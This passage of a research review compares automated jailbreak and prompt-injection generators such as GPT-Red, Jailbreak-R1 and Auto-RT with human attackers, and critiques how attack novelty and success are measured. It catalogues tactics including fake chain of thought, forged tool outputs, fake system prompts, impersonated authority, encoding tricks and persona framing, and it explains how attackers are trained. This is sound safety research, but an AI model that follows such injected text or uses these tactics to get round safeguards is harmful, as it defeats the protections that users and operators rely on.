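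People in the later Gray Swan competition knew the fake chain of thought tactic and used it a lot, in 13,878 attempts. (Dziemian and colleagues call these "submissions", but the counts for all 27 strategies add up to four per attempt, which is the average they report, so they must be attempts.) Its success rate was 4.3%, the highest of the 27 strategies, but the second-highest was 4.1% and the rate for all attempts was 3.2%, so first place could easily be luck. Attempts usually combined several strategies, and most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the tactic works by itself.

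Wallace and colleagues don't say when GPT-Red found the tactic, but their paper suggests an earliest date. They say they trained GPT-Red's predecessors over the previous six months, and the paper cites a blog post from 25 March 2026, so those six months began in late September 2025 at the earliest. People had been using the tactic in public since spring 2025. OpenAI could have found it earlier without reporting it, but nothing in the paper suggests this. People had therefore almost certainly used the tactic before GPT-Red found it. It is still unknown whether GPT-Red found it before Ye and Cui did.

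GPT-Red may still have discovered the tactic independently. It had no human seeds that we know of, and it could have worked out the tactic from the defenders' replies. But this is hard for an outsider to check, because the tactic may already have been in the training data of GPT-5.5, its starting model. OpenAI also had plenty of chances to see human versions, since it sponsored the earlier Gray Swan competition, received the attacks on its own models from the later one, and held the contest that Ye and Cui won. There is no evidence that any of this material reached GPT-Red, but showing that the discovery was independent would require checking everything the model learned from, which only OpenAI can do.

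Whether the tactic counts as new would change again under a coarser taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis classify forged reasoning as a fabricated conversation turn, along with invented user or assistant messages. Under that classification, GPT-Red found another version of a technique that people had used on chatbots for years.

### GPT-Red's other attacks

Wallace and colleagues publish many other examples, and the table compares a selection of them with the 27 human strategies. We matched them using only descriptions of the attacks, because nobody has put the attacks through the competition's labelling process.

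| Attack in the GPT-Red paper | Closest human strategy |
|---|---|
| Command output that reports a set-up error, with a "fix" that installs the attacker's code | Fake error state and recovery procedure |
| Tool result that imitates a test harness and dictates the reply | Forged tool output, scripted message |
| Document with text that looks like a ready-made tool call | Malicious tool call string |
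| Message with made-up data marking the sender as an administrator | Impersonating authority |
| Text that imitates later, higher-priority system messages | Fake system prompt |
| Banned word built from character codes | Encoding or obfuscation |
| Request for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counts as a violation | None |
| Request for data nested so deeply that the model loses count | None |
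| Request for a search pattern to check that a secret has not leaked, which has to contain the secret | None |
| Series of queries that narrows down a secret number | None |

The Chinese request exploits an ambiguity in the rules, whereas people switched languages to get past filters. It would be a mistake to match the two tactics just because both involve switching languages.

Four of the ten attacks had no human match, which probably reflects the different tasks given to GPT-Red and the human participants more than any difference between people and machines. All four come from direct prompt injection, where the attacker writes to the model as a user or developer and tries to break a higher-priority rule, such as keeping a number secret or producing valid data. The competition asked people to make an agent take a harmful action, with text planted in one place and a single turn for the agent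 to respond. They had no reason to break a formatting rule and no way to ask the agent a series of questions. Wallace and colleagues also credit the Chinese, nesting and search-pattern attacks only to "an attacker LLM", so GPT-Red itself may not have written them.

A fairer comparison for the attacks on secrets would use games in which people try to trick a model into revealing a password. Two of these, Tensor Trust and Gandalf, have attracted many players. Asking for something that contains the password is an obvious move, so someone has probably tried it. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that the raw Gandalf logs, with over 40 million submissions, are private, so a tactic can be common among people and still be missing from every public corpus.

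### Whether a shared taxonomy keeps growing

If researchers agreed on one taxonomy, they could ask whether newly reported attacks fit into it or force it to grow. Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas, published in October 2026, partly for this purpose. It sorts prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text, and ignores what the attacker wants and how the text reaches the model. Its six classes cover what an attacker can change while the request stays the same:

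- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easy the text is to read
- the reason to comply
- the situation the model thinks it is in
- the form of the response

Below these are 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

The test of the six classes covered 44 earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes, with 1,488 categories in total. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the means of delivery. None of the 1,488 required a seventh class. The six classes also covered attacks that people often propose as new kinds. Gradual escalation over several turns was classed as a use of commitment, which belongs with reasons to comply, and GCG's gibberish strings were usually classed as text that is hard to read.

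Every attack so far has fit one of the taxonomy's top-level classes. This is weaker evidence against new tactics than it looks, because the rules make it hard for an attack not to fit. Every injection contains some instruction, so a text that fits no other class goes into the first one. Damianakis and Psounis also knew about the earlier schemes when they designed the classes, so the classes should fit the attacks they already knew.

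Their conditions for adding a class are strict too. The attacks must work in a way that no existing class covers, even if a new technique were added to it. They must appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and there must be a separate kind of defence against them. These rules are sensible for keeping a taxonomy stable, but a tactic that one generator had just invented could not meet them, however original.

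Damianakis and Psounis expect the lists of techniques and sub-techniques to keep growing, so those are better places to look for discoveries. Even there, a change in which known techniques attackers use can look like a discovery. Damianakis and Psounis compared the benchmark templates with 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant with live defences. Techniques that make text hard to read appeared in 69% of the competition's templates but only 5% of those from benchmarks. The participants used old techniques that the benchmarks mostly left out. A generator facing similar defences would probably do the same, and a researcher who compared its attacks only with benchmarks could mistake these techniques for new ones.

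Researchers have yet to properly test whether generators find tactics that people have not used. They could freeze the October 2026 list of techniques and have labellers match later attacks to it, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote each one. Labellers could answer "none of these" when no technique fits. If generators do find new tactics, labellers should give that answer more often for machine-written attacks than for human attacks on the same tasks.

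## What changes when the human seeds are removed

To test whether human seeds help or hinder a generator, a researcher would run it twice against the same target, with the same judge and the same number of attempts, and give it human jailbreaks in only one of the runs. Labelling attacks without knowing who wrote them could show whether the generator's tactics are new, but not how the seeds affected it.

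Several things besides the human seeds could affect the comparison. Fine-tuning an attacker on human jailbreaks also teaches it to write attacks in the right format, so the unseeded version should get equal training in that format from other data. Neither version's instructions should name any tactics. A larger set of successful attacks will usually contain more tactics, so the researcher should compare equally large samples of successes. Reinforcement learning can produce different attacks in different runs, so each version should be trained several times.

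The main result would be a list of the tactics in each version's successful attacks. If seeds limit what a generator finds, the unseeded version should succeed with tactics that the seeded one never uses. If seeds help a generator find new tactics, the seeded version should find more tactics that are in neither its seeds nor the unseeded version's list. If reward matters more than seeds, the two lists should become more similar as training continues. The experiments below mostly report success rates and text similarity, so they test these predictions only indirectly.

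### Training with and without imitation

*Jailbreak-R1* comes closest to this test. Its researchers trained two attackers from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their training was the same except that one began by imitating jailbreaks and the other, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, skipped that stage.

To make the imitation data, the researchers collected jailbreak prompts from WildTeaming and removed those that were very long or had drifted from the original request. They used k-means to pick a varied set of 2,000 from the rest. The Qwen model used these as examples to write attacks on other requests, and wrote out its strategy before each attack. The seeded attacker learned from these imitations.

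Both attackers then went through two stages of reinforcement learning. The first rewarded varied prompts that stayed on the request, and the second rewarded success against three weakened copies of a target. The table averages the results across eight targets, with success measured on HarmBench requests.

| Measure | With imitation | Without imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 56% |
| Diversity score | 0.98 | 0.86 |
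| Attempts per successful attack (maximum five) | 2.05 | 1.72 |

The seeded attacker produced more diverse prompts than the unseeded one on all eight targets and succeeded more often on all but Vicuna-7B. The unseeded attacker needed fewer attempts when it succeeded, perhaps because it mostly succeeded on the easier requests. The researchers conclude that without prior knowledge of jailbreaks, reinforcement learning tends to settle on a local optimum, an attack that works well enough that the attacker searches less for others. Tava's unseeded attacker similarly settled on hypothetical framing.

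This is good evidence that human seeds don't always make a generator's attacks less varied. It is weaker evidence that seeds lead to new tactics, because the diversity score measures similarity of wording and meaning, and nobody counted the tactics. The researchers had also picked varied examples, so close copies of them would get a high diversity score too.

The imitation stage also taught the attacker to plan. In a separate test, writing out a strategy first helped a model considerably after imitation training, but did not help when the model had only been told to do it. Some of the nine-point gain in success may therefore come from better planning. Training a third attacker on plans and attacks that a model wrote without human examples could separate the effect of planning from that of the human examples.

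### Adding human attacks to a running system

Liu and colleagues tested the reverse with AutoDAN-Turbo, adding seven human strategies from academic papers either at the start, when the library was empty, or after 3,000 iterations without a new strategy. At least three of the seven use ciphers or ASCII art (pictures made from text characters), which an attacker told to look for persuasion methods is unlikely to try.

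| Attacker and target | Measure | None added | Added at start | Added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B against GPT-4-1106-turbo | ASR | 88.5% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| | Strategies in library | 56 | 63 | 70 |
| Llama-3-70B against Llama-2-7B | ASR | 34.3% | 36.3% | 39.4% |
| | Strategies in library | 56 | 63 | 69 |
| Gemma-7B against GPT-4-1106-turbo | ASR | 73.8% | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| | Strategies in library | 73 | 81 | 85 |
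| Gemma-7B against Llama-2-7B | ASR | 36.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% |
| | Strategies in library | 73 | 82 | 86 |

Adding the strategies late raised the attack success rate (ASR), the share of HarmBench requests on which an attack worked, from 88.5% to 93.4%. The paper's abstract highlights this increase.

The library sizes are more informative about discovery. Adding seven strategies at the start increased the final library by seven to nine entries. If all seven entered the library, the system found at most two more strategies than it would have found without them. The early seeds apparently didn't reduce the number it found on its own.

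Adding the same human strategies late increased the library by 12 to 14 entries, five to seven more than the number of strategies added. Liu and colleagues explain that a full library gives the system more to combine the human strategies with, so many of the extra entries are probably recombinations. The late versions may also have run for longer, but extra time alone would probably have added little, because the system had already gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy.

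This result modestly supports the view that human seeds help a generator find new tactics. It also suggests that a developer should run the generator without human attacks until it stops producing new tactics, and then add them. But the counts include a tactic twice if the library lists it under two names, and the version with no added attacks still had some human input, because its summarizer already had a list of 40 human persuasion techniques.

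One of the baselines is also doubtful. With Gemma-7B attacking GPT-4-1106-turbo, this experiment gives 73.8% without the human strategies, while the paper's main results give 83.8% for the same pair. If the higher figure is correct, adding the strategies made Gemma-7B slightly less successful.

### A library taken from research papers

*AutoRedTeamer* reports what happens when its system loses its human attacks altogether. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 0.82 with the full library, 0.78 with only the attacks that the system had proposed, and 0.75 with only the human ones. (The paper's text gives 0.86 for the full library, but its main results also have 0.82, which is probably the right figure.)

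The system did slightly better with attacks it proposed itself than with human ones, but the difference could easily be chance. It was 0.03, or about seven of the 240 HarmBench requests used in the main experiment. The proposed library was also twice as large, with eight attacks compared with four.

The larger problem is that the proposed attacks come from published papers. An agent searches Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for work on jailbreaking from the past year. It scores each paper for the novelty of its method, its difference from attacks already in the library, and its reported results. It then proposes attacks that it takes directly from the best papers or makes by combining ideas from several of them. Another part of the system writes the code and revises any attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time on a small test set.

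The eight resulting attacks include Rainbow Teaming's rewrites, putting a request in the past tense, and planting examples in the prompt, all of which people had already published. *AutoRedTeamer* calls the attacks based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references novel. The "human" library is also a mixture, since it includes PAIR, an attack generator.

The experiment therefore compares a library chosen by people with one that a model chose mostly from people's papers. The result is useful to a developer who wants to keep a test up to date without reading every new paper, but it isn't evidence of what the system would find without human material.

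### Easier targets as a substitute for seeds

One of the best arguments for human seeds is that reinforcement learning needs early successes. Weakening the target can also produce early successes, and Jailbreak-R1 did this in its final stage. *AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses a weakened target, but gives its attacker no starting strategies.

One system trains its attacker using a copy of the target that has been fine-tuned on harmful answers until it resists less. An attack earns one point if it works on the weakened copy and two if it also works on the original. The attacker can therefore learn from attacks that work only on the copy. Before testing a strategy on either model, the system checks that the strategy differs from earlier ones and that the rewritten request keeps its original meaning.

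The paper compares Auto-RT with simpler methods on 16 open models, and the table below gives averages over those models. For each machine method, success is the average rate for its 100 best strategies on requests kept out of training. The last column shows the results of repeating the attack after the target has received defences against the first round of strategies.

| Method | Success | Similarity between strategies | Success after defences |
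|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples in the prompt | 21% | 0.73 | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on strategies that worked | 23% | 0.87 | 6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 22% | 0.57 | 16% |
| Auto-RT | 38% | 0.52 | 38% |
| Fixed human templates | 37% | 0.36 | 13% |

In Auto-RT, plain reinforcement learning did about as well as the two methods that learned from examples, and its strategies were more varied. Imitation gave the least varied strategies of all, the opposite of what happened in Jailbreak-R1. This may be because Jailbreak-R1 selected varied examples and then rewarded variety, whereas Auto-RT's imitation baseline learned from any strategies that had already worked. Those strategies may not have come from people, so the baseline is only a rough guide to the effect of human seeds.

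The human templates were more varied than anything the generators produced, but they lost most of their success once the target had defences against them. We would expect this of a fixed collection, which can't add new strategies as Auto-RT can. A developer might reasonably prefer the human templates for broad coverage today, and Auto-RT for continued testing as a model's defences improve.

Much of Auto-RT's improvement on some targets came from the weakened copy. Against Gemma 2 2B, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 6% of the time. Adding the early checks alone raised this to 7%, the weakened copy alone to 25%, and both together to 48%. So early successes matter, but they don't have to come from human jailbreaks.

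### Restoring refusals one step at a time

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, use a series of weakened targets. They train an adapter, a set of changes to the target's weights, that almost stops it from refusing. They then reduce the adapter's strength in steps. The weights at step k are

Wₖ = W₀ + (k/K) ΔW

where W₀ is the original weights, ΔW is the adapter's changes and K is the number of steps, normally five. Training starts at k = K, where the target rarely refuses, and ends at k = 0, the original model. The attacker moves on when the judge gives its latest prompts an average score of at least 60 out of 100.

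The size of the steps matters. With only two steps, all three attackers reached the original target but failed against it. Ten steps worked about as well as five.

Burzyński and colleagues picked prohibited requests for which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed thousands of times, and trained a separate attacker on each request. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of request and target, although this rate ranged from below 1% to 61% of single attempts. Direct training on the original target failed completely in 11 of the 12, even though those attackers had received extra training to keep them from refusing to write attacks.

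Direct training did much better when one attacker learned from eight requests at once, probably because the easier requests supplied the early successes. On requests not used in training, it succeeded in 56% of attempts against gpt-oss-120b, compared with 54% for the curriculum. Against Gemma 4, direct training succeeded in 7% of attempts and the curriculum in 44%. An earlier method that uses a weakened target in a different way did better than both, with 63% on gpt-oss-120b and 60% on Gemma 4.

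These results weaken the case for using human seeds to start training. They don't show whether seeds would have led the attackers to different tactics, because Burzyński and colleagues did not run a version that began with human jailbreaks.

### Many attempts and no supplied strategies

The basic version of *Jailbreak-Zero* has no training stage, so it doesn't need early successes to learn from. Its attacker, which receives no human strategies, writes between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts in one go. A small open model answers each prompt five times, and the system keeps only the prompts that get a harmful answer every time. These usually also work on the intended target.

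The paper reports success rates on HarmBench of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5. The best competing method that used human strategies reached 97.5% and 60.5%, and needed several turns. An attacker can do very well without a supplied list of tactics. But these methods use different attackers and different numbers of attempts, so we can't tell how much the human strategies contributed.

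Jailbreak-Zero also claims to depend less on "examples", meaning fixed lists of harmful requests. Instead, it describes a whole category of harm and lets the attacker choose what to ask for. Its diversity score counts the distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts, so a generator could score well by using one old tactic on many topics.

Its measure of readability, which it calls fidelity, is more relevant to whether the attacks are like those of humans. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on prompts from real chatbot users and used it to calculate perplexity. Fidelity is then

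perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of generated prompts

averaged over the categories of harm. A score of 1 means that the generated prompts are about as predictable as real ones, and a lower score means that they are stranger.

The researchers can raise this score by mixing the attacker's word probabilities with those of a model trained on user prompts. The more weight they give the user model, the fewer attacks succeed. A developer who wants realistic attacks may accept the lower success rate, but the adjustment also makes an unseeded generator write more like people already do.

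### Why unseeded attackers arrive at human tactics

An attacker that receives no human jailbreaks may still arrive at tactics that humans have used. Burzyński and colleagues found similar strategies in the successful prompts of attackers trained separately against Gemma 4, even when the subjects differed. The prompts often told the target to act as an expert, a professor or a tutor. Many presented the request as teaching or coursework, while others mentioned research or quality control to justify a detailed answer.

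The researchers point out that these roles resemble the persona attacks that people write. They examined examples but did not count how often each tactic appeared, so we don't know how many attacks used other tactics. Even without seeds, the attacker's instructions may also suggest human tactics. As we saw with ATTCK-R, an attacker told to escalate gradually can seem to have discovered that known tactic on its own.

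One explanation is that attacker models learned these tactics in pretraining. Their training data includes jailbreaks, discussions of jailbreaks, and a lot of ordinary role-play, so they generate these tactics first. The other explanation is that the target models also learned from human text and are vulnerable to what persuades people in it. In that text, a professor who is asked for a detailed explanation usually gives one, and a model that has learned this pattern may continue it when it should refuse.

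In the formula for an ideally trained attacker, pretraining sets each prompt's starting probability and the target's weaknesses set its reward. Both explanations could therefore be true, but they have different consequences for a developer. A different attacker model should find different tactics if the attacker's pretraining determines which tactics it finds, whereas even very different attackers should find the same ones if the target's weaknesses do.

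The similarity between Burzyński and colleagues' attackers cannot settle this, because the attackers all started from the same Qwen model and the prompts examined all came from attacks on the same target. AutoDAN-Turbo gives some support to the pretraining explanation, because its library grew when new attackers were used but not when only the targets were new.

The best evidence for the target explanation is how one attacker changed during the curriculum. Its early prompts used openly adversarial scenarios, but it moved to academic and educational framing as the target's refusals returned. The target's responses evidently influenced which tactic the attacker kept using. But this was a single run, and the attacker may have been switching between two tactics it already had.

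Absurd forged reasoning and GCG's gibberish strings show that targets also have weaknesses that have little to do with persuasion. If human tactics still dominate, the attacker's tendencies are probably at least part of the reason.

Safety training could produce the same pattern. Developers want models to help students and scientists, so they may train them to give more detailed answers to people who seem to be either. Expert and classroom roles would then work because of developers' choices about what the model should refuse, and a target with the same pretraining but different safety training might resist them.

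To separate the explanations, researchers could change the attacker and the target independently. They could pretrain two small attackers on the same text, but remove jailbreaks and discussions of them from one attacker's corpus. They would then train both attackers with the same reinforcement learning against the same target, using instructions that name no tactics. If the attacker pretrained on the filtered text also used expert roles, it would have found them without reading jailbreaks. If it succeeded with different tactics, the pretraining explanation would look much stronger. If it failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because the filtering might also have reduced its general skill.

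Even a perfect filter would leave many passages with professors and students in the text, and the attacker could build a role-play attack from those. The researchers should therefore also change the target by training it to resist expert and classroom roles. They could then test a wide range of tactics on the new target, using the same number of attacks for each, before running both attackers again. If the pretraining explanation is right, the attackers will move to another tactic they already used often. If the target explanation is right, they will move to whichever tactic now works best, even if they rarely used it before.

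Another test would take less compute because it needs no new pretraining. Researchers could measure how often an untrained attacker uses each tactic and how often the tactic works, then check which rate better predicts the tactic's share of attacks after training. In a hypothetical example, expert roles appear in 10% of the untrained attacker's prompts and work 5% of the time, while an odd format appears in 0.1% and works half the time. An attacker that writes 64 prompts per training step would try the odd format about once every 16 steps, so it would have a fair chance to learn it. If several independent runs still ended with expert roles, the attacker's initial use of them would explain the result better than their success rate.

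## How machine attacks compare with held-out human attacks

Unseeded attackers often arrive at tactics that people already use. To measure this overlap, researchers can compare a generator's attacks with held-out human attacks, meaning those left out of its seeds and training data.

Comparing machine attacks with held-out human attacks could show whether the generator succeeds more often than people do, whether it covers the tactics they use, and whether it finds tactics they have not used. These are separate questions, because a generator could succeed more often than people with a single known tactic, or use every human tactic without adding a new one. Most published comparisons measure only success, so they are at best indirect evidence about tactics.

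### Where people did better

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the data company Scale AI, collected 537 jailbreak conversations by human red-teamers. The red-teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which the reported success rates of automated attacks were in the single digits.

The human attackers could build up to a request over several messages, though, while the automated attacks had only one. Part of the gap therefore came from the number of turns. Measuring that part would require giving both sides the same number of turns. Newer generators such as ATTCK-R attack over several turns, so the 2024 gap is a poor guide to how today's generators compare with people.

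Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2025. Their contest offered $20,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents, and they also gave 29 of its scenarios to their search attack. Each scenario paired a defence with a particular model. As noted earlier, the search broke 69% of these shared scenarios, while people collectively broke all of them. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, while the best participant needed as few as 50.

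The human score of 100% counts every scenario that anyone in the crowd broke. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The search had one run per scenario and no restarts. Nasr and colleagues say that its results varied a lot between runs, so several independent runs would probably have raised its score. More queries per run might not have helped, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

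Comparing the search with individuals gives a much closer result. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, which a program doesn't do.

A third way of counting, which scores people by their average submission, would reverse the result. Against GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.4% of people's submissions succeeded, depending on the challenge and the defence. The search eventually succeeded in 47% to 81% of its scenarios against the same model. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the average submission to represent people, because many submissions came from beginners or from participants who sent the same thing repeatedly, possibly with a script. Their warning is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to object that a crowd's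 best result is a hard standard for a single run of a program.

The reinforcement-learning attacker might have done better than the search, but it ran on other benchmarks. The contest therefore compares people with the search attacker, whose weights never changed.

The evidence on tactics is thinner. Nasr and colleagues report that the search tried various encodings, several languages, formats such as code and poems, and disguises such as a system log. They noticed no completely new strategy "at a glance" that was missing from the literature or the internet. A glance could easily miss a rare tactic, but the remark counts against the idea that adaptive search routinely produces new ones.

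The nine or so scenarios that people broke and the search did not are the obvious place to look for human tactics that the search lacked. People may have used different tactics there, or the same tactics with better wording. The contest also favoured tactics that fit into a few words, because participants lost points for every token and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Its attacks would therefore be a poor reference for long tactics, such as filling the prompt with examples.

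### GPT-Red against the contestants

Wallace and colleagues reported the opposite result in 2026. They rebuilt scenarios from the late-2025 Gray Swan competition, removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement of July 2026, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

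GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target first. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests, and it also tended to run more tests. GPT-Red's lead over people therefore came partly from being able to test drafts and partly from its self-play training.

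The contestants could test drafts too, but under different conditions. The column for GPT-Red shows its usual set-up in training.

| | Contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Varied experience, and no knowledge of which model they faced | Long training against OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 |
| Information at the start | The whole conversation so far and the exact harmful action | Usually the latest user message, the text it could change and the goal |
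| Feedback on a draft | The agent's reply, with judges' scores if the contestant submitted the attack | Judges' feedback, sometimes the agent's full run, and often token probabilities |
| Method of testing | A web interface | A tool for querying the target, and a terminal for writing programs |

Token probabilities are especially useful because they show GPT-Red which of two failed drafts made the harmful action more likely. A person whose draft fails sees only a refusal, or an agent that carries on with its task. In one published example, GPT-Red wrote a program that tried five variants of an attack five times each, then submitted one that had worked every time. A person could do the same by hand, but it would take much longer.

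Wallace and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps when the number of attempts is held equal. In an experiment on direct prompt injection, with another model as the attacker, they compared sequentially refined attacks with independent attempts. The refined attacks succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of queries.

It is less clear what the 13% for people measures, because the paper calls it an average attack success rate without saying what it averages over. Across all models, about 13% of the attacks that contestants submitted for judging succeeded (8,648 of 67,634), but this match may be a coincidence. The figure can't be the crowd's joint result, because Dziemian and colleagues report that contestants together broke every model on at least 35% of the scenarios available for it. It is also too high to be the success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5% for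 any model.

Wallace and colleagues most likely ran the recorded human attacks against GPT-5.1 and averaged the results. If so, many of the attacks were probably aimed at other models. Only 109 of the 2,679 successful attacks in the competition's benchmark targeted GPT-5.1, which joined the competition halfway through and received fewer attempts than any other model.

The two contests probably scored people in opposite ways. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a success for people if anyone broke it, and under that rule people would have scored at least 35% against GPT-5.1. If Nasr and colleagues had averaged over submissions, people would have scored lower than the search attack. GPT-Red may well outperform people under any scoring rule, but we can't tell by how much.

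Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not generate. The competition's fixed tasks gave people little chance to do so. They also had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges, as the red-teamers did in 2024. GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks.

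The higher success rate also doesn't show that GPT-Red used tactics the contestants didn't. Both used fake chain of thought, for example. Human attempts that included it succeeded 4.3% of the time across all the models. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks of this type too, and OpenAI reports that they succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the machine's attacks were direct prompt injections and people's attempts included all their failed drafts. But they do show that two attackers can use the same tactic with very different success rates.

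### Replaying human attacks against GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so testing it on human attacks indirectly tests whether GPT-Red covers human tactics. If GPT-Red's attacks had left out an important human tactic, GPT-5.6 might still be vulnerable to it. Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the Gray Swan competition against GPT-5.6, and all of them failed. The automatic judge counted one as a success, but a person checked it and found that the judge was wrong.

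This is some evidence that GPT-Red's attacks covered the human tactics. Contestants had used at least the 27 strategies on the competition's list, and the replay found no strategy that still worked. But GPT-5.6 could have resisted a tactic without having been trained on it. In several published examples, it reasons that an instruction is untrusted because it came from a tool's output. A model that has learned to check where an instruction came from can ignore a false emergency, a forged log and a promise of reward, even if GPT-Red's attacks had used only the forged log.

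The people who wrote the replayed attacks had also adapted them to models from 2025 and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6. Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often failed when they ran it again on the same model. Attacks that had worked on weaker models did especially badly against stronger ones. For example, none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

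Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of the 2,679 benchmark attacks without training on GPT-Red's attacks, so a strong model can come close to GPT-5.6's result by other means. We can't compare the two results exactly because Wallace and colleagues don't say how many attacks they replayed, but any improvement from GPT-Red looks small on this test.

A model can resist fixed attacks and still fail against an adaptive search, as Nasr and colleagues showed in their tests of defences. GPT-5.6 has also passed a harder test than the replay, since fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks worked on it in the competition scenarios. However, GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. If GPT-Red never uses some human tactic, neither the training nor the test would reveal a weakness to it.

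Reasoning may also have helped GPT-5.6 resist some of the attacks. Wallace and colleagues ran it at roughly a high reasoning level, while most models in the competition, including GPT-5.1, had reasoning switched off. But in the one direct comparison Dziemian and colleagues made, replayed attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it, so reasoning alone would probably not explain GPT-5.6's result.

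GPT-5.6 also had a wide range of other safety training, and there is no published version of it trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The closest comparison is a smaller experiment in which Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. Defenders trained by self-play became more robust than those trained against fixed attackers, whether or not the fixed attackers could test drafts. The experiment measured robustness as an average over tests of direct prompt injection. In the final evaluation of GPT-5.6, five of the six such tests used attacks from trained attackers, and the sixth, the password game Tensor Trust, used attacks by people. If the smaller experiment used the same tests, its average mostly shows how well defenders resisted machine attacks.

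The competition attacks may not have been fully held out either. Wallace and colleagues call them "held-out human attacks" but don't explain how the attacks were kept out of GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI had received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, which Dziemian and colleagues shared to support research on robustness. Training on them would have been a legitimate use. OpenAI said the scenarios were new, but that statement was about GPT-Red's training and doesn't settle what GPT-5.6 was trained on. The human attacks were probably held out of the stage that used GPT-Red's attacks, but they, or close copies, could have been included elsewhere in GPT-5.6's training.

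A stronger test would train two copies of one model, one on GPT-Red's attacks and the other on an equal number of human attacks, with everything else the same. New people and new runs of GPT-Red would then attack both copies. If the copy trained on GPT-Red's attacks resisted people as well as the other copy did, that would suggest that GPT-Red's attacks cover human tactics well. If the copy trained on human attacks resisted new human attacks but still failed against GPT-Red, GPT-Red's attacks would have something that the human attacks lacked. The difference might only be better wording, so researchers would still have to examine the tactics.

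### More attempts without new tactics

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) show most clearly why a higher success rate does not measure novelty. For *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, they analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform where people try to get past the defences of language models, usually to extract a secret. People solved 69.5% of the challenges where they used automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand.

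A person may have devised the attacks labelled "automated" here. Crucible gives users sample code for sending prompts from a program, so a person could think of a tactic and have a script try hundreds of versions. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 also included manual sessions. People solved 63.1% of these mixed cases and 76.9% of the purely automated ones.

The average automated session had 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for a manual one. If a tactic works once in 200 tries, eight independent tries would succeed at least once about 4% of the time, and 472 independent tries of the same tactic would do so about 91% of the time.

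Mulla and colleagues separate the method of carrying out an attack from the technique it uses. They report that techniques usually done by hand had a success rate 37.1 percentage points higher when people automated them.

In one example, a chatbot had access to a database with a forbidden table. An automated session failed 613 times before a request got the table's contents. That request misspelled the table's name, placed it in a code comment and assured the chatbot that the query was safe and allowed. Misspelling was one of the ten styles in Rainbow Teaming's grid, and people have falsely claimed permission almost since jailbreaking began. The script found a working combination of existing tactics through repeated attempts.

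The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers classified sessions as automated or manual partly by their number of requests, so some of the difference in the number of attempts comes from the definition. People who can script an attack are probably also more skilled than the average user. Mulla and colleagues also note that people tend to automate only when a challenge is too hard to solve quickly by hand, which makes the two sets of cases hard to compare. This tendency also helps explain why successful manual attacks took much less time.

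The Crucible study suggests that people are better at creative leaps, citing a user who extracted a secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game. But a language model could easily propose a game too. Most of the scripts on Crucible were probably much simpler than an attack generator such as GPT-Red, so the study is weak evidence about the limits of machine creativity.

### A matched comparison of tactics

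Researchers would need two groups of people as well as a generator to compare tactics properly, because the two groups' tactics would also differ.

Researchers could recruit 100 experienced red-teamers and randomly split them into two groups of 50, A and B. The generator would make 50 separate runs, matching the size of each group, with no shared memory. All the attackers would face the same targets and scenarios, with the same number of queries and turns. The generator would not see token probabilities unless people could see them too. Since 50 runs of one model would probably vary less than 50 people, using several attacker models would be sensible.

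The rewards matter as much as the queries. A prize for the most successes encourages people to reuse one template, and Dziemian and colleagues found contestants who used a single one across many scenarios. A prize for the shortest attack has the bias described above. The researchers should instead pay people for each different tactic that works, and instruct the generator to look for different tactics too.

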